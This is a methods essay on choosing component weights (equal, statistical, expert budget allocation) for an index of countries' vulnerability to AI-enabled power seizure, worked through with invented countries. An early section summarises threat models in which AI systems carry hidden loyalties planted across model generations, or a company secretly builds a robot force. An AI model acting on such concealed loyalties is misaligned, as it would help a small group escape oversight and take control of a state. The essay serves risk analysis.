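# Choosing weights for an index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure: expert, statistical and equal weights

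## What the weights in a vulnerability index do

A composite index combines several component scores into a single score for each country. The OECD's Better Life Index, for example, averages scores for matters such as health, housing and income. Whoever builds an index has to decide how much each component counts by choosing weights, which are the numbers that multiply the component scores before they are added together.

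An index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure would score countries on how easily a small group could use AI to take control of the state. The natural candidates for its components are institutional weakness, civil-military exposure, elite concentration and AI exposure, each scored so that higher means more vulnerable. AI exposure is higher when AI that could help someone seize power is more widely used in a country and controlled by fewer people. Nobody has yet seized a state this way, so there are no past cases to check the weights against.

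### Why these four components

The main account of the risk is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A sufficiently capable AI workforce would end that dependence.

AI could help a person or small group seize power in several ways. AI systems in an army or a ministry might be openly loyal to the person at the top. They might also be secretly loyal to someone else. For example, the head of an AI company could have each generation of systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until systems with that loyalty are used in the armed forces. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves, which would give them abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking that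 nobody else could match. Forethought expects that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a seizure.

Institutional weakness matters because a leader trying to seize power has to get past courts, legislatures and independent agencies. A head of state who is already free of those checks can more easily insist that military AI obey presidential orders. Cheap AI labour would also let that leader use legal powers that now go unused for lack of staff, for instance by enforcing laws selectively against opponents.

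Civil-military exposure is how easily someone could turn a state's armed forces against it. Forethought argues that mature democracies seldom see coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Autonomous weapons would remove that safeguard wherever they replaced soldiers. A plotter would not need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

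Elite concentration measures how few people hold political and economic power. If many actors have strong AI, they can check one another. But a government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is true of governments that depend on oil revenue.

AI exposure separates this index from an ordinary index of coup risk. An AI system with open or secret loyalties is most dangerous once the army or the government runs on it. A power seizure doesn't strictly require such deployment, though. Forethought also describes a company that has far better AI than anyone else and secretly builds a robot force, in a country whose own military has automated nothing. AI exposure overlaps somewhat with elite concentration because its definition includes "under the control of few people", so an index builder would have to avoid scoring the same few owners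 twice.

None of this settles which component matters most. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to less, about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These figures are weak support for weighting institutional weakness heavily, because they are gut estimates, some of them passed through a simple model, and they concern control of the whole world. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which depends little on how easily that autocracy could fall to a coup.

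### Indices that already exist

No published index appears to score countries on their vulnerability to an AI-enabled power seizure, though several cover related subjects. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) tracks governments' commitments and progress on responsible AI, and CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks the AI policies and practices of 80 countries. Both measure how well a country governs AI, but a country with excellent AI policies on paper could still have little to stop a president from seizing power.

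*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed, Hung and Wypyski, describes a more closely related pilot index named CORDA, which scores 27 countries on five drivers (economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarisation) and takes their simple mean. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, with higher meaning safer, and the ten safest countries are all liberal democracies. However, CORDA concerns backsliding, which is slower and broader than a seizure of power. None of its drivers concerns the armed forces, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot leaves out AI inside the executive branch, which is central to Forethought's account.

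The ranking of democracies also depends partly on the design of the index. Of its 117 indicators, 88 measure the health of democracy without reference to AI. The team included them so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capability. That choice may well be right for backsliding, but it is still a decision about weights, even though the index reports only a simple mean.

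*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest proposal on AI and power. Its index would compare academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments in pairs. For each pair, it would describe one group's power over the other along several dimensions, including the resources the first group holds (such as data or money), its means of using them (such as passing a law), which aspects of the other's behaviour it can affect, and how far it can change them. Kim and colleagues doubt that a single number could sum up an actor's power, because the dimensions may not be commensurable, but they leave room for some aggregation.

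The index has not been built. Its final form is left to a process modelled on the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts would settle the list of actors, the indicators, the data sources and whether measures are comparable. Weights are not among the listed topics. The finished index would not rank countries, so anyone who wanted a country index would have to start almost from scratch.

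### The formula and its trade-offs

The usual formula is a weighted sum. For each country,

index = (w₁ × institutional weakness) + (w₂ × civil-military exposure) + (w₃ × elite concentration) + (w₄ × AI exposure)

where the four weights w₁ to w₄ sum to 1. Four invented countries, with invented scores from 0 to 100, will show what the weights do.

| Invented country | Institutional weakness | Civil-military exposure | Elite concentration | AI exposure |
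|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a rich democracy with heavy AI use | 20 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Q, middling on everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| R, a fragile state with little AI | 80 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| S, an autocracy with heavy AI use | 70 | 55 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose AI exposure has a weight of 0.4 and the other components have weights of 0.2 each. The invented country P then scores 4 + 4 + 6 + 36 = 50. Q and R also score 50, and S scores 73.

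P and R tie because of how the weights trade one component off against another. One extra point of AI exposure adds 0.4 to the index and one extra point of institutional weakness adds 0.2, so it takes two points of institutional weakness to offset one of AI exposure. This trade-off is the ratio of the weights, 0.4 / 0.2. R is worse than P by 60 points on institutional weakness, 60 on civil-military exposure and 40 on elite concentration, or 160 in all. P is worse than R by 80 points on AI exposure, which at two for one offsets those 160 points. Anyone who adopts these weights is committed to the view that the two countries are equally vulnerable. A slight change in the weight on AI exposure would break the tie, making P the more vulnerable country if the weight rose and R if it fell.

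The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is the standard manual in the field, and both the CORDA pilot and the AI Power Disparity Index follow it. It points out that people generally think of weights as measures of importance, whereas in a weighted sum they work as trade-offs. Someone can say how important AI exposure is without knowing what a point of it represents, but they need to know that to say how many points of institutional weakness would offset one point of AI exposure.

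The meaning of a point depends on how the builder made the scale. A common method, min-max normalisation, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and spaces the rest proportionally in between. Imagine that a new country joins the index with so much AI that every other country's AI score halves. The invented country P drops from 90 to 45 on AI exposure and from 50 to 32 on the index. Neither P nor the weights have changed, but each point of AI exposure now represents twice as much AI. To keep the old trade-off between AI exposure and the rest of the index, the builder would have to change the weights.

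A weighted sum also trades components off at the same rate whatever their scores, so a high score on one can always make up for a low score on another. That is debatable for this risk. R has almost no AI, so it is odd to rate it as vulnerable to an *AI-enabled* seizure as P because of its weak courts and restless army. One alternative is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the same weights, Q stays at 50, P falls to about 40, R to about 34 and S to about 72. The weights are still trade-offs, as the OECD notes, but the rate now varies with the scores, and a very low score is harder to make up for. This change can move real rankings a good deal. In the CORDA pilot, New Zealand drops from 10th to 19th of 27.

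There is a fair case for the geometric mean here, because an AI-enabled seizure seems to need both an opening and the AI to exploit it. But a country with little AI today could import a lot of it quickly, so a score near zero would be falsely reassuring. The weighted sum is also easier to explain and remains the most common way to build an index.

### Correlation, parts and symptoms

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures whether countries with high scores on one component tend to have high scores on another. In the invented example, institutional weakness, civil-military exposure and elite concentration correlate positively with one another, with values between 0.80 and 0.96. AI exposure correlates negatively with institutional weakness (about −0.68), civil-military exposure (about −0.86) and elite concentration (about −0.39).

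Those numbers illustrate a plausible but unproven pattern, that richer and better-governed countries adopt AI sooner. Four countries are far too few to establish the real correlations, which would require scoring a large number of actual countries. Without the invented autocracy S, AI exposure would correlate at exactly −1 with every other component, so that one country accounts for the difference between −1 and −0.39. A world with more autocracies like S might well show no negative correlation.

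Index builders care about correlation mainly because of double counting. If two components measure the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights. Suppose that weak institutions, exposed armies and concentrated elites were a single condition under three names. Their weights of 0.2 each would give that condition a total weight of 0.6, more than AI exposure, which has the largest single weight. Correlation is also one reason why a component's actual influence on countries' scores can differ from its weight.

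Two indicators can be highly correlated without double counting the same thing. In the OECD's example, an index of firms' readiness for e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. An index builder could treat the two as redundant and reduce their weights, or decide that they capture different aspects of adoption and leave the weights unchanged. The choice depends on what each indicator is for, so statistics alone can't settle it.

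An indicator can be a part of what an index measures or a symptom of it. Fever, aches and a cough are symptoms of influenza. They tend to occur together because they share a cause, so a doctor who forgets to ask about the cough can still make a decent guess. A household's mortgage, car loan and card balance are parts of its debt. They need not rise and fall together, and leaving out the mortgage gives the wrong total however well the other two correlate. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes indicators that define a concept from indicators that reflect one hidden variable. When indicators define the concept, dropping one changes what the index means, and correlations among them matter much less.

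On Forethought's account, the four components are parts of the risk. If they were symptoms of one hidden vulnerability, a negative correlation like the one in the example would make heavy AI use a sign of safety, which is close to the opposite of the argument for including it. The case is less clear for the other three components. Weak courts, a politicised army and a narrow elite may each make a seizure easier in a different way, but they may also all result from the same authoritarian past. Only the second explanation gives a builder some reason to reduce their combined weight.

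### Fitting weights to outcomes

Much of this argument would be unnecessary if AI-enabled power seizures had a record of outcomes, as ordinary coups do. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200, and an article from the London School of Economics, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, describes statistical models built and tested on data from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024.

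A simple version would work as follows. A researcher collects component scores for each country in each year, along with a note of whether a coup followed. In a logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds of a coup is a weighted sum of the scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

Here p is the probability of a coup, the x's are the component scores and a is a constant that sets the general level of risk. A computer searches for the values of a and the b's that make the recorded history most probable. If all the b's are positive, dividing each by their total gives weights that sum to 1. The ratio of two b's is then a trade-off based on the historical record. It is the number of points on one component that raise the odds of a coup as much as one point on another. The researcher can also check the fitted model against years that were not used to fit it.

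Research on wellbeing uses the same idea, with life satisfaction as the outcome. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that weights obtained this way reflect statistical association rather than normative importance. This is a serious problem for an index of how well a society is doing, but much less so for an index of risk, because there we mostly want to know what is associated with the event.

For AI-enabled seizures, the outcome column is all zeros. Lowering a pushes every predicted probability towards zero, so the computer can keep improving the fit indefinitely by lowering a, whatever the b's are. Putting all the weight on elite concentration therefore fits the data as well as using four equal weights. Another decade without a seizure would only add more zeros, which wouldn't help choose between them.

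Data on ordinary coups could help a little in setting the relative weights of institutional weakness, civil-military exposure and elite concentration, provided those components work in the future as they have in the past. Forethought's central argument gives some reason to doubt that they will, because the need for willing soldiers has protected many countries so far. The coups of 1980 to 2024 also contain almost no information about AI exposure, and the weight on AI exposure determines whether the invented democracy P or the invented fragile state R ranks as more vulnerable.

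## The case for equal weights

Index builders cannot settle the weights from a record of past seizures, so they could avoid favouring any component by giving each of the four a weight of 0.25. The invented countries then score 40 for P (the rich democracy with heavy AI use), 50 for Q, 60 for R (the fragile state with little AI) and 71.25 for S. P and R tied when AI exposure had a weight of 0.4, but with equal weights R is clearly more vulnerable than P.

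Equal weighting is the most common scheme in published composite indices. Builders often choose it because it is simple, or because nobody could agree on other weights. A more serious argument comes from psychologists who study prediction, who hold that people are good at choosing which variables matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. On this view, a builder should take the experts' list of variables and add them up.

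### The evidence from prediction

The best-known defence of this view is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model here is a weighted sum used to predict some outcome. Dawes calls it "proper" if the weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, as in a regression on past coups, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, a random draw or a decision to make them all equal.

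The main example is graduate admissions. In spring 1969 the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict those ratings from students' scores on a standard entrance test, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. When he fitted weights to half of the students and tested them on students outside that half, the predictions correlated at 0.38 with the faculty ratings. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings of the applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the later faculty ratings.

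The numbers in the last four columns are correlations with the outcome. The committee's figure is the least reliable of the three. Only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. All 23 had also been admitted, so the figure doesn't measure any skill the committee had at spotting very weak applicants. The larger studies that Dawes lists beside this one are better evidence against human judges.

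| Outcome | Cases | Variables | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, produced the column on random weights by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for each study, fixing only the signs so that every variable counted in the right direction. Even these weights did better on average than the judges.

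Dawes explains the pattern with a study of Hodgkin's disease by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Doctors looked at biopsies from 193 patients, coded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. The doctors had identified features that predicted survival but combined them poorly, which is the reason for the advice to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

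Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights in one row of the table, the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 78 patients for every variable. This fits the same article's rule of thumb that a researcher may need as many as 15 to 20 observations per variable before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. The Illinois study had nine per variable. Wainer (1976) explains in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that fitted weights need many observations because they partly fit the noise in the sample and a few extreme cases can pull them a long way. Equal weights avoid both problems because they don't come from the sample.

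So the evidence favours equal weights only where data are scarce. By the rule of thumb, an index with four components would need 60 to 80 observations, including some seizures.

### When there is no outcome to predict

Dawes also discusses cases where nobody can measure the outcome. Suppose an admissions committee wants students who will achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well or observe until at least 20 years after the students finish their doctorates. The committee still has reason to think that it goes with intelligence, past accomplishment and, Dawes adds, an ability to bluff colleagues. Test scores, grades and letters of recommendation measure these respectively. The committee can add them up instead of relying on its overall impression of each applicant.

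An index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure is in much the same position. Forethought's account lists factors that make a seizure easier and gives the direction of each factor's effect, but not its size. The analogy is weaker in one respect. Psychologists trust equal weights because they have tested them against grades and diagnoses many times, and none of the studies that Dawes reports concerns a rare political event. If AI exposure mattered five times as much as elite concentration, the admissions data would not show it. Dawes dismisses this sort of objection, writing that people who said other outcomes would give other results had had 25 years to produce an example and had failed. His reply is fair for outcomes that somebody could have checked, but it is less convincing for AI-enabled power seizure, where nobody can check the outcome.

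The article's most political example is a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point ammunition and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet ought to do and asked ballistics experts how well each bullet did it. The policymakers named three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. They could not agree on how much each should count, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights. The city council accepted the bullet with the best total, which stopped attackers more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure people.

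Equal weights were more useful here for reaching a settlement between people who disagreed about values than for measuring how good each bullet was. The new bullet beat the old one on every aim, so it would have scored higher under any set of positive weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that, by Dawes's count, no other bullet beat outright.

### Why different weights often give the same ranking

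The defence of equal weights also has a mathematical side. Take two components, X and Y, and standardise them, which means rescaling each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the correlation between them. If one builder uses the index aX + bY and another uses cX + dY, the correlation between the two indices is

[ac + bd + r(ad + bc)] / √[(a² + b² + 2abr)(c² + d² + 2cdr)]

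Suppose one builder thinks Y deserves twice the weight of X and the other thinks the reverse. Their indices are X + 2Y and 2X + Y, and the formula reduces to (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two indices |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

The two builders disagree by a factor of four about the trade-off between X and Y. This makes little difference to the indices when X and Y have a strong positive correlation, because a country that is high on one is usually high on the other. But if the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, their two indices are uncorrelated.

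The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general version of the reassuring half of this in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). When there are many variables and they correlate positively, almost any two weighted sums of them correlate highly. A simple case shows why. Suppose every pair of variables correlates at r, and each builder's weights sum to 1. The covariance between the two indices, which is the top half of the correlation formula, is then

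r + (1 − r)(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

where the a's are one builder's weights and the b's are the other's. With 50 variables and one set of equal weights, the second bracket comes to 1/50. Almost everything left is r, which is the same whatever the other builder's weights are. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) draws the practical conclusion for decisions such as selecting people from the top of a ranked list, where changing the weights barely changes the order.

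Four components are not many, though. The bracket is then 1/4, which leaves more room for the weights to matter. Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out in 1975 how much. If k components all correlate with one another at r, the lowest possible squared correlation between an equal-weight index and any other index with positive weights is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

as McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, restates it. The worst case is a rival index that puts all its weight on one component. With four components that correlate at 0.5, even that rival has a correlation of 0.79 with the equal-weight index. With uncorrelated components the figure is 0.50, and at −0.2 it falls to 0.32.

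Wainer asks how much accuracy a builder loses by using equal weights when the true ones are different. Imagine uncorrelated, standardised components whose true coefficients could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The builder uses 0.5 for all of them. For each component the loss is the square of the gap between 0.5 and the truth, which averages 1/48. With two components the builder gives up about 4% of the variance in the outcome on average. (The printed theorem has 1/96 per component, which is half of what its own assumptions imply.)

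This loss is small, but the theorem covers fewer cases than it seems to. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a linear composite of predictor items to differential item weighting*, points out that uncorrelated components explain a share of the outcome equal to the sum of their squared coefficients, which cannot exceed 1. If four coefficients vary around an average of 0.5, their squares sum to more than 1. The theorem's assumptions can therefore hold for at most three components, and the index has four.

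Rozeboom still accepts the general tendency and offers a better formula for it. For uncorrelated components with equal spreads, the squared correlation between an equal-weight index and an index with other weights is 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of those other weights divided by their average. Weights of 0.4 on AI exposure and 0.2 on each other component give v² = 0.12 and a correlation of about 0.94. Positive correlations among the components usually raise this figure. But Rozeboom warns that the tendency holds only on average. Two sets of weights with the same v can produce indices that correlate very differently with the equal-weight index if some weighted combinations of the components vary much more than others.

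### Direction and negative correlations

Wainer sets two conditions for using equal weights. The builder has to know whether each component raises or lowers vulnerability, and should drop any component whose direction is unknown. The components should also correlate positively with one another.

Experts may disagree about the direction of any component, but AI exposure needs the most care. Dawes requires that a higher score on each variable go with a higher outcome, regardless of the other variables. AI use alone would probably fail that test, since heavy use might protect a country where many actors can check one another but endanger one where a few people control everything. AI exposure avoids this problem only because its score combines use with concentrated control.

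The condition on correlations fails in the invented example, where AI exposure correlates negatively with every other component. The six correlations among the four components average about 0.13. Einhorn and Hogarth's formula gives a worst-case correlation of 0.59 for that average, but it assumes that all pairs correlate equally. On standardised scores, AI exposure has a correlation of about −0.40 with the equal-weight index. Countries with more AI exposure therefore tend to score as *less* vulnerable to an AI-enabled seizure, which is strange for an index meant to measure that vulnerability.

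Analysts often reverse a scale to remove negative correlations. This is harmless for test questions, since a question about sadness can be scored as one about happiness. Reversing the AI exposure scale would make all the correlations positive, but the index would then count concentrated control of AI as protection against AI-enabled power seizures.

McClelland argues that negative correlations are normal whenever people have a real choice to make. A commuter, for example, can ignore any route that is both slower and more expensive than another. Among the remaining routes, the cheaper ones are slower, so low cost and speed correlate negatively. In another of McClelland's examples, two attributes correlate at −0.93 and have true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights then capture only about 12% of the variation in the true scores.

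The Denver bullets look less encouraging for equal weights because stopping power and the avoidance of injury correlated at −0.98. McClelland finds that only three of the 80 bullets could come first under any weighted sum of the two. If the right weight for stopping power was 0.7, the bullet chosen with equal weights would have had 65% of the best one's value.

I don't think this objection carries over in full, and there are two reasons for holding some of it back.

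An index ranks every country rather than picking a single winner, so it includes many easy comparisons in which one country is worse on every component. Any positive weights get those right. Negative correlations between components also don't always make equal weights perform badly. Dawes notes that selection tends to make the predictors correlate negatively among admitted students, yet equal weights reached 0.48 in the Oregon study, compared with 0.54 for the best possible weights for that sample. In the invented example, however, only one of the six pairs is easy, because S is worse than Q on every component. The other five pairs all involve trade-offs.

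As a compromise, McClelland proposes asking only for the order of importance. With four components, the most important gets 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1, and dividing by 10 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One test used 24 cars and the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights for 11 features. The top car under equal weights scored 59 points on the club's scale. The top car under rank weights scored 68 and was also the top car under the club's full weights. If experts ranked AI exposure first, then institutional weakness, civil-military exposure and elite concentration, country P would score 49 and country R 51, whereas equal weights put them 20 points apart.

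### Equal shares of what?

Another difficulty with equal weighting, whether or not the components are correlated, is that someone has to decide what counts as one component. Three of the four components describe a country's politics and one describes its AI. A builder could just as reasonably group them differently, for example by averaging the three political scores first and then giving politics and AI half the index each.

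| Equal weight for each of | Weight on AI exposure | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four components | 0.25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 71.25 |
| Three groups: armed forces, institutions with elites, AI | 0.33 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Five components, with AI exposure split into two | 0.40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 73 |
| Two groups: politics, AI | 0.50 | 56.7 | 50 | 43.3 | 74.2 |

All four rows use equal weights, and all the countries are invented. The five-component row assumes that each country scores the same on both halves of AI exposure. S ranks first in every row, but P and R swap places between the first row and the last.

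If all the components had the same spread and every pair correlated at 0.5, the index with four equally weighted components and the index with two equally weighted groups would correlate at 0.97, so the choice between them would matter little. If the components were uncorrelated, the correlation between the two indices would be 0.87. In the invented example it is 0.47, and without the autocracy S it would be exactly −1.

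The three political components deserve separate shares if they are distinct parts of the risk, but a single share may be enough if they all have the same cause. Equal weighting provides no way to choose between these groupings. It also makes the weight on AI exposure depend on how many other components the index has. If the builder adds a fifth component for control of the media, the weight on AI exposure drops from 0.25 to 0.20, even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

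Large indices have the same problem. Italy's statistics office, for instance, sorts 134 indicators of wellbeing into 12 dimensions of unequal size, so the dimensions and the indicators cannot both have equal weights.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the scores are scaled. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add raw test scores, which ran from about 500 to 800 for plausible applicants, to grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, and standardises both first. In the invented example, all the scores already run from 0 to 100, but AI exposure varies more across countries than the other components do. Standardising would make a point of AI exposure count for only 62% to 74% as much as a point on another component. Weighting components equally per point is therefore a different rule from weighting them equally per standard deviation, although both put the four countries in the same order here.

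### A rule that anyone can check

Defenders of equal weights can concede much of this and still reply that a simple rule is open and hard to manipulate. Anyone with the component scores can easily recompute the index. The builder can't tune the weights against a particular country, so a government that dislikes its position can't accuse the builder of doing so. These advantages matter for an index that would show heads of state how easily others, or they themselves, could overthrow their country's institutions.

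In 1970, Dawes was on a university committee that had to cut fellowships. Dawes suggested dividing the cuts using a point system based on defined measures, including each department's merit and need. Colleagues replied that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later they adopted such a system because they realised they could not defend cuts based on intuition.

The weak point in this reply is the grouping. A builder who wants P to look worse than R can leave the weights equal and merge the political components. Publishing the grouping, with reasons, before anyone scores a country would remove most of the opportunity to do this, but it would not show whether AI exposure should count for a quarter of the index or a half. Dawes leaves the choice of variables to experts, who would presumably also decide whether politics is one variable or three. That decision sets the weight on AI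 exposure, so the builder might as well ask them about the weight directly.

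## Expert weights by dividing points among components

A weight expresses a judgement about causes and trade-offs that can't be derived from the component scores. The invented democracy P scores 90 on AI exposure, and would do so whether AI made seizures of power much easier or made no difference. The judgement has to come from somebody who knows how coups work or what AI systems can do.

An expert who supplies weights leaves the combining to a computer, so Dawes's evidence that experts combine information poorly does not count against asking them for weights. The weights may still be wrong.

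### The four phases of budget allocation

Budget allocation is the simplest way to collect expert weights. The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes four phases. The builder selects experts, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the builder averages the answers. In an optional fourth phase, the experts repeat the exercise until their answers converge.

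Builders often choose the panel informally. *Step 5* (d'Hombres, 2019), a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, describes the panel for a poverty index. It had 42 experts from 10 countries, mostly from UN agencies and universities. The builders had no list of qualified people to sample from. The choice of experts mattered because those from China gave very different answers from the others on ten of the index's subcomponents. D'Hombres advises builders to sample from a list where they can, balance the experts' backgrounds and get as many replies as possible, perhaps by paying for them.

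For the second phase, suppose an expert gives 25 points to institutional weakness, 20 to civil-military exposure, 15 to elite concentration and 40 to AI exposure. Dividing by 100 turns the points into weights. In the second row of the table, the expert has moved five points from institutional weakness to AI exposure.

| Invented expert's points, in the order above | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
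| 25, 20, 15, 40 | 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| 20, 20, 15, 45 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 73 |

P rises from last place to second, and the fragile state R falls from second to last. Moving a single point would have put P ahead of R, but many people would never make such a small change. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, compared five ways of asking for weights and concluded that the results differ because people choose their answers from a limited set of numbers. If this expert gives points only in multiples of five, the order of P and R depends partly on rounding.

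In the third phase, builders sometimes adjust the average. In another of d'Hombres's examples, 17 experts worked in three groups on an index of cultural and creative cities. Their answers for its three parts averaged 43.3, 35 and 21.7, but the final weights were 40, 40 and 20, which one of the groups had proposed. An average can also hide disagreement among the experts.

In the fourth phase, the experts see the group's results and can revise their own points, as in the Delphi method. This is useful if they first disagreed because they knew different things, but less so if they just drift towards the average, so the builder should collect reasons along with the points.

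Experts who divide 100 points must do some arithmetic to make their weights add up. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements*, tested how this affects accuracy by asking people to judge the lengths of lines in bar charts, a task with right answers. Individuals were more accurate when they rated each line on a fixed scale than when they divided 100 points among the lines. The difference disappeared when the researchers combined the answers into group estimates, so it should matter little for a panel's average.

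### Long lists, urgency and splitting

The OECD expects inconsistent answers when experts divide points among more than ten indicators, because they must keep so many comparisons in mind. Experimental evidence supports this concern more strongly than it supports the cutoff of ten indicators. Thompson, Iacovou and Shirland (2006), in *A Comparison Of Evaluation Techniques For Decision Analysis Involving Large Attribute Sets*, had 165 business students weigh 20 features of a job. Some students divided 100 points among all 20 features, while others ranked the features in groups of three and a computer calculated the weights.

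Reversing the order of the list changed the average weights by a total of 20.9 for the students who divided points and 17.2 for those who ranked groups of three. Different students saw each order, so part of each change is due to chance. Dividing points took 3.5 minutes on average, against 14.9 for ranking, but the students rated it as somewhat harder. Thompson and colleagues did not test a shorter list, so their results can't show at what length the problems begin. Four components should be manageable, provided the builder doesn't ask about all their indicators at the same time.

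Another fault is that experts may give points for urgency. In the OECD's example, an expert gives ozone emissions more weight because governments have done too little about them. An expert who thinks governments are neglecting military AI might likewise give AI exposure 60 points to raise the alarm. The closest evidence comes from opinion polls. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that when people name the most important issue, their answers mostly reflect how serious a problem it currently is. Experts may be more careful than poll respondents, but a builder can reduce the risk by asking them how much each component helps a plotter, without using the word "importance".

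Experts also tend to give a component more points after the builder has split it into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, broken down into three to six attributes. The objectives with more detail received significantly more weight under several weighting methods. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed experiments on splitting in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, and every one found this effect. In some, it appeared even though the researchers had told people to avoid it.

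*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. For example, an expert might believe AI exposure deserves 30 of 100 points but move only halfway there from an equal share. With four components the equal share is 25, so AI exposure gets 27.5. If the builder splits AI exposure into AI use and concentrated control, the equal share falls to 20, so the two parts start with 40 points between them and end up with 35. The builder's grouping would therefore still have some influence on the weights when experts choose them, though it would not determine them completely, as it does under equal weighting.

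This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from averages. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) show in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that average weights across a large group tend towards equal shares, so the averages are weak evidence of how any one person assigns weights.

Asking in two steps does not remove the problem. Suppose the expert first divides 100 points between politics and AI, then divides the politics points among the three political components. Marttunen and colleagues report that people avoid giving the main branches very high or very low weights, which leaves less for each component in a branch that has many. Their own analysis of 61 environmental and energy decisions also suggests that two-step weights are sensitive to differences in the number of components per branch. An expert who would give AI exposure 30 points when dividing them among all four components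 might well give it 45 when dividing them between AI and politics. A builder could ask half the panel each version of the question and compare the weights they give AI exposure.

### Neglect of how widely scores range

An expert's points can also be ambiguous. The invented expert who gave 40 points to AI exposure and 25 to institutional weakness might mean that a one-point increase in AI exposure matters 1.6 times as much as a one-point increase in institutional weakness. Or the expert might be comparing the full gap between the lowest and highest country scores on each component. In the example, that gap is 80 points for AI exposure, 60 each for institutional weakness and civil-military exposure, and 50 for elite concentration.

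If the expert meant the whole gap, the builder has to divide each answer by the size of the gap and rescale the results to sum to 1. The weight on AI exposure then falls from 0.40 to 0.32. P scores 44.5 and R scores 55.5, so the two countries are 11 points apart instead of 1.

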